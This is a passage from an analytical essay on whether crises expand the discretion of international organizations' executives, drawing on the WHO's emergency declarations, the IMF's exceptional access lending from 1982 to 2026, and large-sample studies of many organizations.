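On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He had spoken to both countries' health ministers but had not yet convened the Emergency Committee. He told reporters three days later that no Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee (WHO 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, though not a pandemic emergency.

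Tedros broke with custom here, but probably broke no rule. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) cites Article 12(2) of the Regulations as the legal basis. Since 2005, when the Director-General and the affected state agree that there is an emergency, this provision has called for the committee's views only on what to recommend. Earlier Directors-General had still asked the committee whether there was an emergency, so the power had existed for two decades before anyone used it fully.

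The disease, the country and the Director-General were the same in 2019, but that year Tedros accepted a third refusal from the committee after more than 1,300 deaths. In 2026 he declared an emergency when the Congolese province of Ituri had 8 laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). Two more people had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala.

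Some of the difference reflects the outbreaks themselves rather than a bolder Director-General. Health workers had an effective vaccine in 2019, but the Bundibugyo species of the virus, which caused the 2026 outbreak, had no approved vaccine or treatment. The high share of positive results in early tests also suggested that many cases had gone unnoticed. Even a cautious official might have acted faster in 2026 than in 2019, but would probably have convened the committee first, since it needed only two days to meet and agree.

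Other checks continued to work. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) shows that the WHO issued temporary recommendations only after the committee met. The Director-General issued new ones in late August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and WHO (2026) announced a further update in late November, again after a committee meeting. The intervals of about three months match the expiry period in the Regulations.

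The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. In November WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. One can't blame the budget cuts for these figures, because the lack of a vaccine and the fighting in Ituri would have made the outbreak hard to control even for a richer WHO. But they show that the power to declare an emergency achieves little without the means to deal with it. By 20 May Tedros had released US$3.9 million from the contingency fund, the part of the response he could pay for on his own authority.

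### Did each crisis start from a higher level?

The comparison below covers all three measures. It omits mpox because fewer than five years have passed since the 2022 declaration.

| Crisis | Written powers afterwards | Practice in later crises | Money and staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Much wider | Chan used them in 2009, with the committee's advice | Budget grew, mainly through earmarked gifts | Codification with new checks |
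| Swine flu, 2009 | The same | Committee members' names became public; Chan acted late in 2014 | Outbreak budget fell by about half | Mild rollback, outside the written rules |
| Ebola, 2014 | The same | Tedros waited for the committee in 2019 and 2020 | New fund and emergencies programme, with an oversight committee | No seized power to keep, but more resources |
| COVID-19, 2020 | New highest alert level | Tedros overruled the committee in 2022 and acted before it met in 2026 | Growth until 2024–25, then cuts | Modest codification with light new checks |

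The WHO's written powers fit the ratchet view. They grew after SARS, grew a little more after COVID-19, and never shrank, even when much of Europe was angry about swine flu. Funding rose and fell, and member states unhappy with the WHO found it the easiest thing to change.

Practice fits neither pattern, since the Director-General acted boldly in 2003 and 2009, cautiously from 2014 to 2020, and boldly again in 2022 and 2026. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory explains the first two crises well, but it explains less about 2014, when critics complained that the WHO had done too little. A simpler explanation is that each Director-General tried to avoid the last mistake. The WHO was slow after it was accused of overreacting in 2009, and it became quick after critics called it slow in three epidemics. If this explanation is right, the next unnecessary alarm could make a Director-General hesitant again even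 if the rules stay the same.

Directors-general may also act more freely when they no longer need governments' votes. Brundtland was about to leave in 2003, and Tedros had won his second and last term two months before he overruled the committee on mpox. But Chan was also in her final term in 2014 and still held back.

Tedros's term ends in August 2027. If his successor also declares an emergency before hearing the committee, as Tedros did in May 2026, and governments again do not challenge it, declaring first will have become the WHO's practice rather than only Tedros's.

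## Who gains the discretion, staff or powerful states? The IMF since 1982

The WHO's emergency powers consist mostly of warnings and advice, whereas the IMF lends money to governments that are running out of foreign currency. In a crisis, it may have to decide within days whether to lend tens of billions of dollars. When it departs from its usual practice to make such a loan, the extra discretion may belong to its staff, or to a few finance ministries that find the IMF a convenient way to get the loan made.

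### How the IMF decides on a loan

Each member pays in a quota, which depends mainly on the size of its economy and determines most of its votes and how much it can borrow. Access limits, set as percentages of quota, cap what a country can normally borrow in one year and what it can owe in total. If the annual limit is 200 per cent, a country with a quota of 1 billion can normally borrow up to 2 billion in a year. The IMF counts in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies and usually worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

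IMF staff negotiate each loan with the borrowing government. In return, the government promises policy changes, known as conditionality, such as a smaller budget deficit or the sale of a state bank. The IMF pays in instalments, so it can stop paying if the government breaks its promises. The Managing Director takes the finished agreement to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent all the member states and cast weighted votes.

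On paper, this gives the Managing Director a great deal of power. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, explains that the Board cannot amend a loan, because the staff have already settled the terms with the borrower, and that the Board's votes are almost always unanimous. Directors take no part in the negotiations unless they represent the borrower, and they never see the briefing papers that set the limits on what the staff may agree to. The IMF officials Stone interviewed defended this secrecy by saying that a director who knew the staff's bottom line might reveal it to the borrower.

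The United States, which has about 17 per cent of the votes, finds out in other ways. Its director on the Board routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions before and after their trips to Latin America. In the biggest cases, such as Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations. The secrecy therefore mainly keeps information from smaller shareholders. The United States may already have influenced a proposal by the time it reaches the Board, and this influence wouldn't be visible in a unanimous vote.

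### Does disagreement among states free the staff?

In *Distribution, information, and delegation to international organizations* (2009, first published in 2006), the political scientist Lisa Martin examines when the Board gives the staff more discretion. According to Stone's summary, the staff's autonomy comes from disagreement among the major shareholders and from information that management has and the Board lacks. For example, if the United States wants a loan to carry five conditions and Germany wants ten, the staff can propose any number from five to ten, because any change would make one of the two worse off. If both want ten, the staff must propose ten.

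Martin's test case is the history of conditionality. The IMF's founding treaty didn't provide for it, and the United States insisted on it over the objections of the other members. But the staff came to negotiate the conditions, and over the decades management and staff gained autonomy from the governments on the Board.

Stone thinks agreement among governments, rather than disagreement, explains why they delegate so much to the IMF. The major shareholders and the staff all want borrowers to stabilize their finances and open their markets, so the shareholders have little need to supervise the staff closely. The shareholders disagree about when to make exceptions. A government may care more about keeping a friendly regime in power than about that regime's budget deficit. Stone argues that the other leading states let the United States take temporary control in such cases, as long as it doesn't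 do so too often, because this keeps it committed to the IMF. He developed the argument further in his book *Controlling Institutions* (2011).

On this theory, a crisis can reduce the staff's autonomy, because staff have the most freedom with ordinary borrowers in ordinary times and the least when an important country is in serious trouble.

To test this, Stone collected data on the conditions the IMF set for 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into nineteen categories, such as limits on foreign debt or banking reform, and counted how many applied at each review. The average was about six. If the United States intervened to help its friends, countries important to it should have faced a narrower range of conditions, but only when they badly needed the loan, since a government would not use up its influence in Washington over a small matter. Stone found this pattern.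 He also found that the staff did not impose a wider range of conditions on borrowers just because they were desperate, which a bureaucracy bent on increasing its own influence would be expected to do.

This is good evidence against the view that the staff are power-hungry. It is weaker evidence of American control, because Stone infers American intervention from the number of loan conditions. The staff might ease the terms for a large, fragile country on their own, since its collapse would also damage the IMF. His count also omits policies that a government must adopt before the Board approves the loan, which can be the harshest terms.

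Martin and Stone may both be partly right. Broad agreement among governments could explain why they gave the staff so much to do, while disagreement over a particular loan could give the staff more discretion. Their theories conflict when an important borrower is in financial trouble and the major shareholders are divided, because Martin's argument implies that the staff will have more freedom in that case and Stone's implies that they will have less.

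### Mexico, 1982: pressure on the banks

In August 1982 Mexico told its foreign bankers that it could not repay them on time. It owed about US$80 billion abroad, much of it to American banks. Each bank wanted its money back, and an IMF loan to Mexico might just have gone to repay them.

On 16 November the Managing Director, Jacques de Larosière, met leading bankers in New York. He told them that he would not recommend a loan to the Board until the banks promised to lend Mexico another US$5 billion, and he gave them until 15 December. He had no authority over private banks, but he controlled whether a proposal reached the Board, and the banks stood to lose heavily if it did not. The Board approved the loan on 23 December, after the banks had promised most of the money.

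De Larosière took the initiative, but he had powerful support. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said publicly on the day of the meeting that bank regulators should not criticize new loans of this kind. The IMF's own loan also stayed within normal limits, allowing Mexico to borrow about SDR 3.6 billion over three years, or 450 per cent of its quota, the maximum under IMF policy at the time. De Larosière had extended his office's influence over the banks without requiring any member state to give anything up.

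Five years later, the practice was still in use under the name "concerted lending". By then the IMF had demanded new bank loans for Brazil, Argentina and several other debtors. But the banks had become harder to persuade, and a second large package for Mexico took from 1986 until the spring of 1987 to complete. The banks had also learned that they could hold up an IMF loan by refusing to contribute. In 1989 the Board allowed the IMF to lend to a government that was still in dispute with its banks, which removed the main reason for concerted lending. The practice had lasted about seven years and never became a permanent power of the Managing Director.

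The debt crisis had a more lasting effect on the staff's workload. According to Stone, loans with substantial conditions rose from 26 per cent of the IMF's lending in the 1970s to 66 per cent by the end of the 1980s, partly because of Latin America and partly because of new lending to Africa.

### Mexico, 1995: a loan overnight

Mexico faced another crisis in December 1994, when it devalued the peso and foreign investors lost confidence. President Bill Clinton asked Congress for US$40 billion in loan guarantees, but Congress resisted. On 31 January 1995 he announced that he would instead lend US$20 billion from a fund that the Treasury could use without a vote. At the same time, IMF Managing Director Michel Camdessus raised the IMF's planned loan from US$7.8 billion to US$17.8 billion.

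The loan came to about SDR 12.1 billion, or 688 per cent of Mexico's quota, when the normal limits were 100 per cent a year and 300 per cent in total. The Board approved it the next day, though several European directors, including Germany's and Britain's, abstained in protest at the short notice. Camdessus did not have to break a rule. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Arora, de Las Casas and colleagues, 2024), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explains that a clause dating from 1979 and 1983 let the Board exceed the limits in "exceptional circumstances", which nobody had defined.

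The major shareholders disagreed about this loan, which by Martin's argument should have given the staff more freedom. Camdessus did act boldly, and the divided Europeans did not stop him. But he did what the United States, the largest shareholder, wanted, so it is hard to say how much of the freedom was his. He would probably have found it much harder to arrange a similar loan overnight against American wishes.

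In September 1995 the Board adopted a fast-track procedure, the Emergency Financing Mechanism. Management had to tell the directors as soon as it wanted to use the procedure, and the directors would be ready to decide within about three days of receiving the staff's report. They thus accepted the speed that had annoyed some of them in February in return for a right to earlier notice.

By 2000 loans as fast and as large as Mexico's had become an established option for the IMF. The IMF used the new procedure in the Asian financial crisis of 1997. That December it agreed to lend South Korea SDR 15.5 billion, about 1,940 per cent of Korea's quota. In the same month it created a type of loan with higher interest rates and no upper limit. Arora and colleagues count eleven loans above the normal limits between 1995 and 2002, to countries including Russia, Brazil, Türkiye and Argentina.

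### The rules of 2002 and 2003

These loans worried governments for several reasons. Private investors might lend carelessly to a country if they expected the IMF to rescue it. Smaller members suspected that the IMF made exceptions mainly for countries with powerful allies. Argentina had also defaulted at the end of 2001, even though the IMF had increased its loan twice within a year. In April 2002 the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, called on the IMF to keep its loans within the normal limits unless there was a good reason for an exception.

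In September 2002 the Board adopted an exceptional access policy. A country hit by a sudden flight of capital could borrow above the normal limits only if it met four criteria:

- It needed more than the normal limits allowed.
- There was a high probability that its debt would remain sustainable.
- It had good prospects of borrowing from private investors again before it had to repay the IMF.
- Its policies had a reasonably strong prospect of success, given its government's capacity to carry them out.

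The Board also required staff who had not worked on the loan to evaluate it within a year of its end.

In February 2003 the Board added rules about its own involvement. Management had to consult the directors informally as soon as it thought an exceptional loan might be appropriate, and to send them a short note at least two hours before the meeting. It also had to consult them before concluding negotiations and before anyone announced the size of the loan. According to Arora and colleagues, the aim was to stop critical decisions from being "taken outside the Board in direct interactions between management and key shareholders". So the rules restricted both the staff and the direct dealings with management through which, according to Stone, the United States gets its way.

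The Board kept a good deal of flexibility, however. It refused to cap exceptional loans and left the old clause on exceptional circumstances in place. In September 2003 it used the clause to lend Argentina SDR 9 billion, although the country was restructuring its debts and met neither the debt criterion nor the market criterion.

Five years later, in early 2008, the rules were intact but hardly tested. Arora and colleagues list every exceptional loan from September 2002 onwards, and the first that the Board approved under the four criteria went to Georgia in September 2008. Before that, Brazil, Argentina, Türkiye and Uruguay had all borrowed under the old clause. The Board was not necessarily evading its own policy, since the criteria did not cover every kind of crisis and there were few crises between 2004 and 2007. But the criteria cannot have restrained much lending in those years.

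The global financial crisis brought the rules into regular use. In 2009 the Board doubled the normal limits to 200 per cent of quota a year and 600 per cent in total. It also applied the four criteria to every exceptional loan, which in effect ended use of the old clause. The IMF could lend more, but it had less legal room to lend outside the criteria.

### Greece, 2010: an exception in the loan papers

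The IMF got around this in the next large crisis. In the spring of 2010, Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates. The IMF planned to lend alongside the euro-area governments, but its staff could not say that Greek debt was sustainable with high probability. Under the criteria, the IMF therefore could not lend until Greece had restructured its debt, which meant losses for its creditors. European governments opposed restructuring because their countries' banks held Greek bonds and the euro area had no rescue fund to contain a panic.

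The staff proposed a third option, which became known as the systemic exemption. It would let the IMF lend even when a country's debt was not highly likely to be sustainable, if there was a serious risk that the crisis would spread internationally. On 9 May the Board approved the loan of SDR 26.4 billion, or 3,212 per cent of Greece's quota, and changed the policy in the same decision.

Most directors had little chance to consider the change. The staff put it in their report on the Greek loan instead of a separate policy paper, and directors received that report only a few days before the meeting. According to Arora and colleagues, an earlier evaluation had found a strong perception that many directors had no real opportunity to do so. Yet the Greek case was one of the few in which management held extra informal sessions with the Board during the negotiations. Management consulted the directors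 about the loan but gave them little warning that it would change the rule for every country.

The episode fits Stone's theory fairly well. The countries with the most at stake were the large European shareholders, and the United States also feared that the crisis would spread. Several directors from outside this group had serious doubts about the loan but lacked the votes to block it. Stone's article concentrates on American influence, and he found systematic evidence of other states using the same informal methods only in Europe's former African colonies. The Greek case suggests that a group of European states can use them elsewhere too.

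It is less clear that the staff gained anything. They drafted the exemption and would judge in future whether a crisis threatened other countries. But if they had been free to follow their own assessment of Greek debt, they might have insisted on restructuring. The exemption spared them from choosing between applying their own debt criterion and satisfying the governments that wanted the loan.

Much of Europe had wanted the exemption in 2010, and the IMF used it again for Ireland, Portugal and, in 2012, a second Greek loan. The United States helped to end it once the danger had passed. In December 2015 Congress approved a long-delayed increase in IMF quotas and pressed for the exemption to go, and the Board repealed it the next month. The Board thought the exemption had been an unreliable way to stop crises from spreading and had made governments and investors more careless.

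Repeal only partly restored the old rule. The Board created a "grey zone" for debt that is sustainable but not with high probability. A country in this zone can still obtain an exceptional loan if other financing makes its debt safer and gives the IMF more protection. One way is to persuade creditors to accept later repayment, though Arora and colleagues found that no country had obtained an exceptional loan this way. Argentina did borrow under the grey-zone provision in 2018, and its loan eventually reached SDR 40.7 billion, or about 1,280 per cent of quota, the largest in the IMF's history.

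Under the five-year test from the first section, the 2010 exemption would look codified, but a check a few months later would show it had been rolled back. At both dates, the debt criterion was looser than it had been before the Greek crisis.

### The limits of 2020 and 2023

When the Board doubled most quotas in 2016, it lowered the access limits to 145 per cent of quota a year and 435 per cent in total, though countries could still borrow more money than before. After Covid-19 struck nearly every member at once, the Board, on the staff's proposal, raised the annual limit to 245 per cent in July 2020 for twelve months. It later extended the increase to the end of 2021, and it left the total limit unchanged throughout. In January 2022 the annual limit returned to 145 per cent, as planned.

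In March 2023, after food and energy prices rose sharply, the Board raised the limits to 200 and 600 per cent, again for twelve months. This time the increase lasted. In March 2024 IMF directors agreed to extend it to the end of the year. The staff later warned against letting the limits drop and then raising them again after a forthcoming review, which IMF papers called "seesawing". In December 2024 the IMF kept both percentages without an expiry date (IMF 2024). They are 38 per cent above the 2016 limits, according to the IMF's *Comprehensive Review of GRA Access Limits* (2024).

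Other measures from the pandemic are ending. In April 2020 the Board created the Short-term Liquidity Line, a standby credit for countries with very strong economies, and set it to expire after seven years. Only Chile ever took one out. The IMF (2025) announced that the line will close in April 2027, as originally planned. The Board had also raised the total that poor countries could owe under the Rapid Credit Facility, which makes emergency loans, from 100 to 150 per cent of quota for most shocks. In November 2025 IMF directors decided to keep that limit until the end of 2026 and then lower it in two steps of 25 percentage points, returning it to its old level by 2028.

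An expiry date therefore allowed a measure to lapse but didn't guarantee that it would. Whether borrowers still needed the money seems to have mattered more. Few countries wanted the Short-term Liquidity Line, whereas many had come to depend on the higher general limits.

The general limits also stayed in place because the more permanent remedy, raising quotas, was delayed. Higher quotas would let every country borrow more at a given percentage, but an increase requires 85 per cent of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. In December 2023 the governors, who are the members' most senior representatives, approved a 50 per cent increase. In March 2026 it still lacked the consent of enough members to take effect, and a few directors told the Board that implementing it promptly would strengthen the IMF's resources (IMF 2026). The Board has already decided to lower the percentages when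 the new quotas take effect, so that the limits stay the same in SDR. That works out to about 133 and 400 per cent.

Borrowers gained most from these changes, but the staff also gained something. A loan of 180 per cent of quota in one year is ordinary under the new limits, but under the 2016 limits it would have counted as exceptional and brought extra consultation and scrutiny. Arora and colleagues note that the temporary increase in the limits kept some loans below the threshold.

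### More money, but more freedom?

| Episode | Who pushed for it | Who gained most | What remained five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1982 | Managing Director, with support from central banks | Managing Director, in relation to private banks | Concerted lending, in decline; it ended in 1989 |
| Mexico, 1995 | US government and Managing Director | United States and large borrowers | Fast-track procedure and much larger loans |
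| Access rules, 2002–03 | G7 governments, then the Board | The Board as a whole, at least on paper | Four criteria, but also the old clause |
| Greece, 2010 | European governments and management | Creditor governments | Systemic exemption, repealed eight months later |
| Higher limits, 2020 and 2023 | Staff, responding to borrowers' needs | Borrowers | Limits of 200 and 600 per cent; other measures due to lapse |

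The IMF can lend more than it could in 1982. It had about US$250 billion available to lend before the global financial crisis and has had about US$1 trillion since the 2010s. In April 2026, its outstanding loans and promises from its general resources came to about SDR 144 billion, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026), the Emirati news agency's summary of the IMF's annual report. Every large crisis seems to have added to the IMF's lending capacity, which fits the ratchet view.

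The rise in percentages exaggerates the growth, however, because quotas have not kept up with the world economy. Arora and colleagues calculate that emerging and developing economies would have needed an annual limit of about 245 per cent of quota in 2023 to match what 100 per cent was worth in 2002, relative to the size of their economies. The new limit of 200 per cent therefore still lets a typical emerging economy borrow less, relative to its size, than it could two decades earlier. Some of what looks like lasting emergency lending is an attempt to catch up with economic growth.

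The IMF's written rules have given its staff less freedom as its lending capacity has grown. In 1995 the Managing Director could propose a loan of any size by calling the circumstances exceptional. Since 2009 he or she has had to show that the borrower meets four criteria and involve the Board early.

In practice the restrictions are looser. Arora and colleagues examined 38 exceptional loans approved from September 2002 on, which made up about a third of the IMF's loans from its general resources but four-fifths of the money committed. Management held the first informal session with the Board each time, but in nearly half the cases the directors received the papers a day or less beforehand, which left little time to consult their governments. In about a third of the cases, the papers did not include even a preliminary loan amount. The Board's calendar shows an informal session before the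 public announcement in only a third of the cases, often on the same day.

This lack of notice presumably affects directors unequally. If Stone is right, the American director will usually know what is coming, while a director who represents twenty African countries may have to rely on the two-page note. Poor compliance with the rules then gives management and the largest shareholders jointly more influence, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them is using it.

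Applying the criteria also requires judgement, because the staff have no agreed method for assessing whether a country will regain access to private lenders or whether its policies will succeed. Critics have accused them of "reverse engineering", or deciding to lend and then finding that the country meets the criteria. Arora and colleagues found no direct evidence of this, but found that forecasts for exceptional loans were even more optimistic than those for ordinary ones. Some staff disagreed strongly with their colleagues' assessments. If the optimism came from pressure by governments, those governments held part of the discretion that the rules appear to give the staff.

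The IMF's lending capacity grew while its staff's formal discretion shrank, and their actual discretion probably grew much less than the sums they handle. The staff are more constrained than they were in the late 1990s, an unusually permissive period. But they negotiate far more detailed conditions with borrowers than they did in 1982, even if they have less say over whether a politically important country gets a loan.

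The IMF has begun to tighten the procedures again. Under the *Management Implementation Plan for the IEO Evaluation of the IMF's Exceptional Access* (Sbrancia, Ari and Yackovlev 2025), directors should generally receive the first note on an exceptional loan a week in advance, and never less than two days. The staff should also assess more candidly why the country needs so much money. But management keeps its freedom over the format, timing and content of the consultations, and it may still withhold the size of the loan while negotiations continue. Management also promises that, after a broader review of how the IMF designs its loans, it will fully review the exceptional access policy for the first time since 2004.

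In *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2025), Sean Hagan, a former general counsel of the IMF, argues that the policy is not working. One proposal for the review would bring back the clause on exceptional circumstances for rare cases in which a loan fails the criteria but the Board wants to make it for strategic reasons. Most directors were willing to consider this in December 2024, though many had reservations about fairness and about the stigma for countries that borrowed under the clause.

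Arora and colleagues think bringing back the clause could make political pressure easier to see, though it may look like a return to the freedom of the 1990s. Under the present rules, a powerful member that wants a doubtful loan approved depends on the staff finding that it meets the criteria. With the clause, a majority of the Board would have to say openly that the loan does not meet the criteria but should go ahead anyway.

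## Are the well-known cases typical? Evidence from many organizations

Much of the research covers the WHO, the IMF, UNHCR and the Security Council, partly because each did something striking in a crisis, and scholars of emergency powers naturally study organizations that used them. Kreuder-Sonnen's definition of emergency politics requires both an expansion of executive discretion and a claim that the expansion was necessary, so it excludes crises in which an executive head did nothing unusual.

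### The crises that nobody writes about

Choosing cases this way can badly mislead a reader about how often crises expand autonomy. Suppose a hundred crises strike international organizations over several decades. In twenty of them the organization's head takes on new powers, and in twelve of those twenty the powers last. A researcher who studies only the twenty will correctly report that emergency powers last 60 per cent of the time. But a reader who concludes that 60 per cent of crises permanently expand secretariats' autonomy will overstate the rate fivefold, because only 12 per cent of them did.

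Case studies of bold responses can't show how often a crisis produces new discretion. They could show how often that discretion lasts if researchers picked enough cases and picked them without regard to how they ended. Kreuder-Sonnen's book covers six emergency powers, four of which lasted. Even if those six were a random sample of all emergency powers, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that last would run from about 22 to 96 per cent. That range is too wide to tell whether emergency powers rarely, commonly or almost always last.

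Case studies are still the best way to find out how a secretariat kept a power it gained in a crisis. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to start from a list of organizations or crises and record what followed in each, including cases where nothing changed.

### Seventy-five organizations in the first months of COVID-19

Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, started from such a list. They took 75 politically important organizations, nearly all of those that Hooghe, Marks and colleagues had scored for delegation and pooling. They searched the organizations' websites for responses to the pandemic between March and June 2020 and scored each response from 0 to 5.

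| Score | Response | Organizations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing, or only statements | 22 | The International Whaling Commission did nothing |
| 2–3 | Existing tasks and tools | 35 | The Universal Postal Union shared advice on disrupted mail |
| 4–5 | New tasks or new tools | 18 | The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe began to provide humanitarian aid |

About a quarter of the organizations expanded what they did, even though the crisis affected almost every government. The standard was also fairly generous, since one new funding scheme could be enough for a score of 4.

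Debre and Dijkstra used an ordered logit model, a type of regression for outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural unit, to explain the differences. The size of the secretariat was one of the best predictors. They report that an organization with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way instead of doing nothing. But a coefficient from this kind of model refers to odds, not probability, so the effect is smaller than that. If an organization had an even chance of reaching a given score, ten times the staff would raise that chance to about 62 per cent.

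Organizations with a broad mandate were also more likely to expand than those with a single task. Debre and Dijkstra found that delegation and pooling, the formal powers that Hooghe and Marks measure, didn't help predict which organizations expanded. The one partial exception was the right to put policy proposals on the agenda, for which the evidence was weak. It also made no difference whether the head of the secretariat had previously been a president, a prime minister, a foreign minister or the head of another organization, although Debre and Dijkstra concede that this is a crude measure of leadership.

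Informal ways of working may take over when the stakes are high. The pandemic also forced many organizations to postpone their annual assemblies, leaving short-term decisions to staff or small executive committees. This would explain why the number of staff mattered more than their legal powers. It is also a reason to expect that staff lost some of their freedom once the assemblies could meet again.

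Large secretariats may have scored higher partly because they publicize their work better. They usually have a press office and a busy website, while a secretariat of twenty people may do useful work and never post anything about it. Debre and Dijkstra accept that their scores partly reflect how well an organization could communicate online.

If the finding is even roughly right, the famous cases come mostly from the kind of organization most likely to expand in a crisis. The WHO, the UN and the European Union have some of the largest staffs of any international organizations, whereas many of the 75 have fewer than fifty officials.

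### Expansion that did not last, and change that came later

Debre and Dijkstra stopped counting in June 2020 because they think that a crisis gives organizations a brief chance to change course and that later developments build on the first response. They assume rather than show that member states will later write some of the new practices into the rules.

Debre and Dijkstra gave the IMF a 4, partly for its new short-term liquidity lines, but the IMF is now letting that facility lapse. At the WHO, by contrast, the main changes to the written rules came in 2024, four years after the supposed window had closed.

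A high score also doesn't show who gained the power to decide. The European Union received a 5 for measures that included a 750-billion-euro recovery fund financed by joint debt. The European Commission used the fund to promote its existing priorities, such as climate policy. But the fund existed only because governments agreed to it, and they fought hard over who would get the money. In the first section's terms, the Union's authority grew a great deal, but the autonomy of its officials may have grown much less.

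### Less free money, more money with strings

*Good Crises Wasted*, a 2026 conference paper by Heerma van Voss and Lenz, tracks the budgets and staff numbers of three global organizations that manage risks in public health, finance and nuclear safety, from their founding after the Second World War until 2020. The conference has published only the abstract, so outsiders can't yet check the models or see which crises drive the results.

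The study matched each organization with crises in its own field, such as epidemics for the health agency. It controlled for the state of the economy and permanent differences between the organizations, and estimated the effect separately for successive years after a crisis. Core budgets and staff grew more slowly after crises. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest after about three to five years, when annual budget growth was one to two percentage points lower than it would have been without a crisis.

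A drop of that size in growth adds up over several years. A hypothetical budget of 100 million dollars growing by 3 per cent a year would reach about 115.9 million after five years. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would reach about 107.7 million, which is 7 per cent less. If growth were half a percentage point lower in the first two years and 1.5 points lower in the next three, closer to the pattern that Heerma van Voss and Lenz describe, the shortfall would be about 5 per cent. The budget still grows every year in both cases, so a reader of the annual accounts might not notice the slowdown. Even after growth returns to 3 per cent, the shortfall remains unless the members deliberately make it up.

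Heerma van Voss and Lenz also looked at what individual rich countries paid the WHO between 1990 and 2020. Countries that had suffered a severe epidemic gave considerably more in voluntary, earmarked contributions, but the increase faded after about two years. Later, even their total payments showed signs of falling.

Heerma van Voss and Lenz think governments want solutions after a crisis but don't want to give secretariats flexible money. That fits both the rollback view and the growth of the WHO's budget after SARS.

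Another possible explanation is that an epidemic or a banking crisis leaves governments short of money, which controls for economic growth may not fully capture. With only three organizations, one unusual episode could also shift the average substantially. The study's data end in 2020. In 2022, governments agreed to raise the WHO's compulsory dues, the opposite of what the study's explanation would predict. The later cuts to the WHO's budget look more like the study's pattern, though they had several causes. One could test the study's explanation by checking whether governments also attach more conditions to core funding after a crisis, since a shortage of money alone gives them no reason to do so.

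### Crises and survival

*Economic Crises and the Survival of International Organizations* (Haftel and Nadel, 2024) found that organizations were less likely to die when their members had more economic crises, even though governments under pressure look for things to cut. The study covered 448 organizations between 1970 and 2014, of which 73 died, meaning that they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed their secretariat. For each year, Haftel and Nadel counted the currency, banking and government-debt crises among an organization's members and estimated how this count changed the risk of death.

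An organization whose members had no crises had about an 86 per cent chance of still existing after sixty years, compared with 97 per cent if its members had six or seven crises a year between them. For organizations with an economic mandate, the figures were 70 and 97 per cent. Crises made no clear difference to the survival of organizations that dealt only with security, social or technical matters. This supports Haftel and Nadel's explanation that a crisis reminds governments why they need an organization that can help with it. In the mid-2000s, for example, so few countries wanted IMF loans that some critics called for closing it. After the crash of 2008, the IMF's members greatly increased its funds.

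The count of crises has a weakness, because organizations with more members will experience more crises and large organizations are also harder to dissolve. Haftel and Nadel controlled for membership and got similar results when they divided the number of crises by the logarithm of the number of members. Dividing by the logarithm only partly corrects for size, because 100 members is ten times as many as 10, but the logarithm of 100 is only twice the logarithm of 10.

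We can also learn little from this result about the organizations in the case studies. Haftel and Nadel found no significant effect for global organizations, and only four of those in their sample died. And an organization can survive with almost nothing to do. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, member states of the Central American Common Market cut its budget severely and left it mostly inactive, but it still existed in the early 1990s, when they decided to give it new powers.

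That recovery fits an earlier study of regional economic organizations. In *The Short and Long(er) of It*, Haftel, Wajner and Eran (2020) followed thirty of them over four decades and measured their institutionalization, meaning the range of subjects they covered and how developed their structures were. Institutionalization stagnated just after an economic crisis and increased in later years. Haftel and colleagues argue that a crisis at first encourages protectionism and nationalism and destabilizes governments, and that business groups and the public later become friendlier to cooperation, while governments use the regional organization to show that they are competent and to improve the economy.

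If this is right, the answer can depend on how long after a crisis researchers make the comparison. They may conclude after one year that governments have turned against cooperation, but find a lasting increase in secretariat autonomy if they look several years later.

### How far the results fit together

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debre and Dijkstra | 75 major organizations | New tasks and tools | 18 expanded within four months |
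| Heerma van Voss and Lenz | Three global organizations | Core budget and staff | Slower growth, most of all after three to five years |
| Heerma van Voss and Lenz | Rich countries' payments to the WHO | Earmarked gifts | Higher for about two years |
| Haftel and colleagues | 30 regional economic organizations | Range of subjects and structures | No growth at first, then an increase |
| Haftel and Nadel | 448 organizations | Survival | Death less likely, mainly for economic organizations |

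These results are compatible. An organization can take on new tasks in the first months of a crisis and receive earmarked donations for two years. Its core budget can then grow more slowly while its members widen its mandate. The WHO has gone through parts of this sequence since 2003. But nobody has followed the same organizations through every stage, so the sequence is a guess based on different samples.

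The main conflict is between the study of budgets, which reports decline some years after a crisis, and the study of regional institutions, which reports growth. Governments may find it easier to agree on a wider mandate than to pay for it. Or regional trade bodies may differ from global agencies that manage risks. Data on the core budgets of the thirty regional organizations would help to decide between these explanations. If those budgets also grew more slowly after crises, the first explanation would be more plausible.

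None of the studies, including the one on slack in United Nations institutions, measures whether an executive head kept any emergency discretion. A board might, for example, allow the head to spend 50 million dollars in an emergency without asking, then withdraw this right three years later but leave the organization with its new tasks and a growing budget. All the measures in the table would show that the organization gained from the crisis, although its head had lost the right to spend without asking.

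Across many organizations, bold expansion in a crisis is probably the exception, at least in the first months. It is more common in the large organizations that scholars like to study, so the case studies make it look more typical than it probably is. Whether heads who gain discretion usually keep it is about as uncertain as it was with only the six case studies.

### The dataset that would answer the question

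The larger set of cases that Vabulas calls for could also show whether organizations use emergency powers more often than they used to.

Each entry in such a dataset would be one organization in one crisis. The researchers would have to choose the crises by their severity, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, without looking at how the organization responded. For financial crises they could use the list by Laeven and Valencia on which Haftel and Nadel relied. For each entry, they would record:

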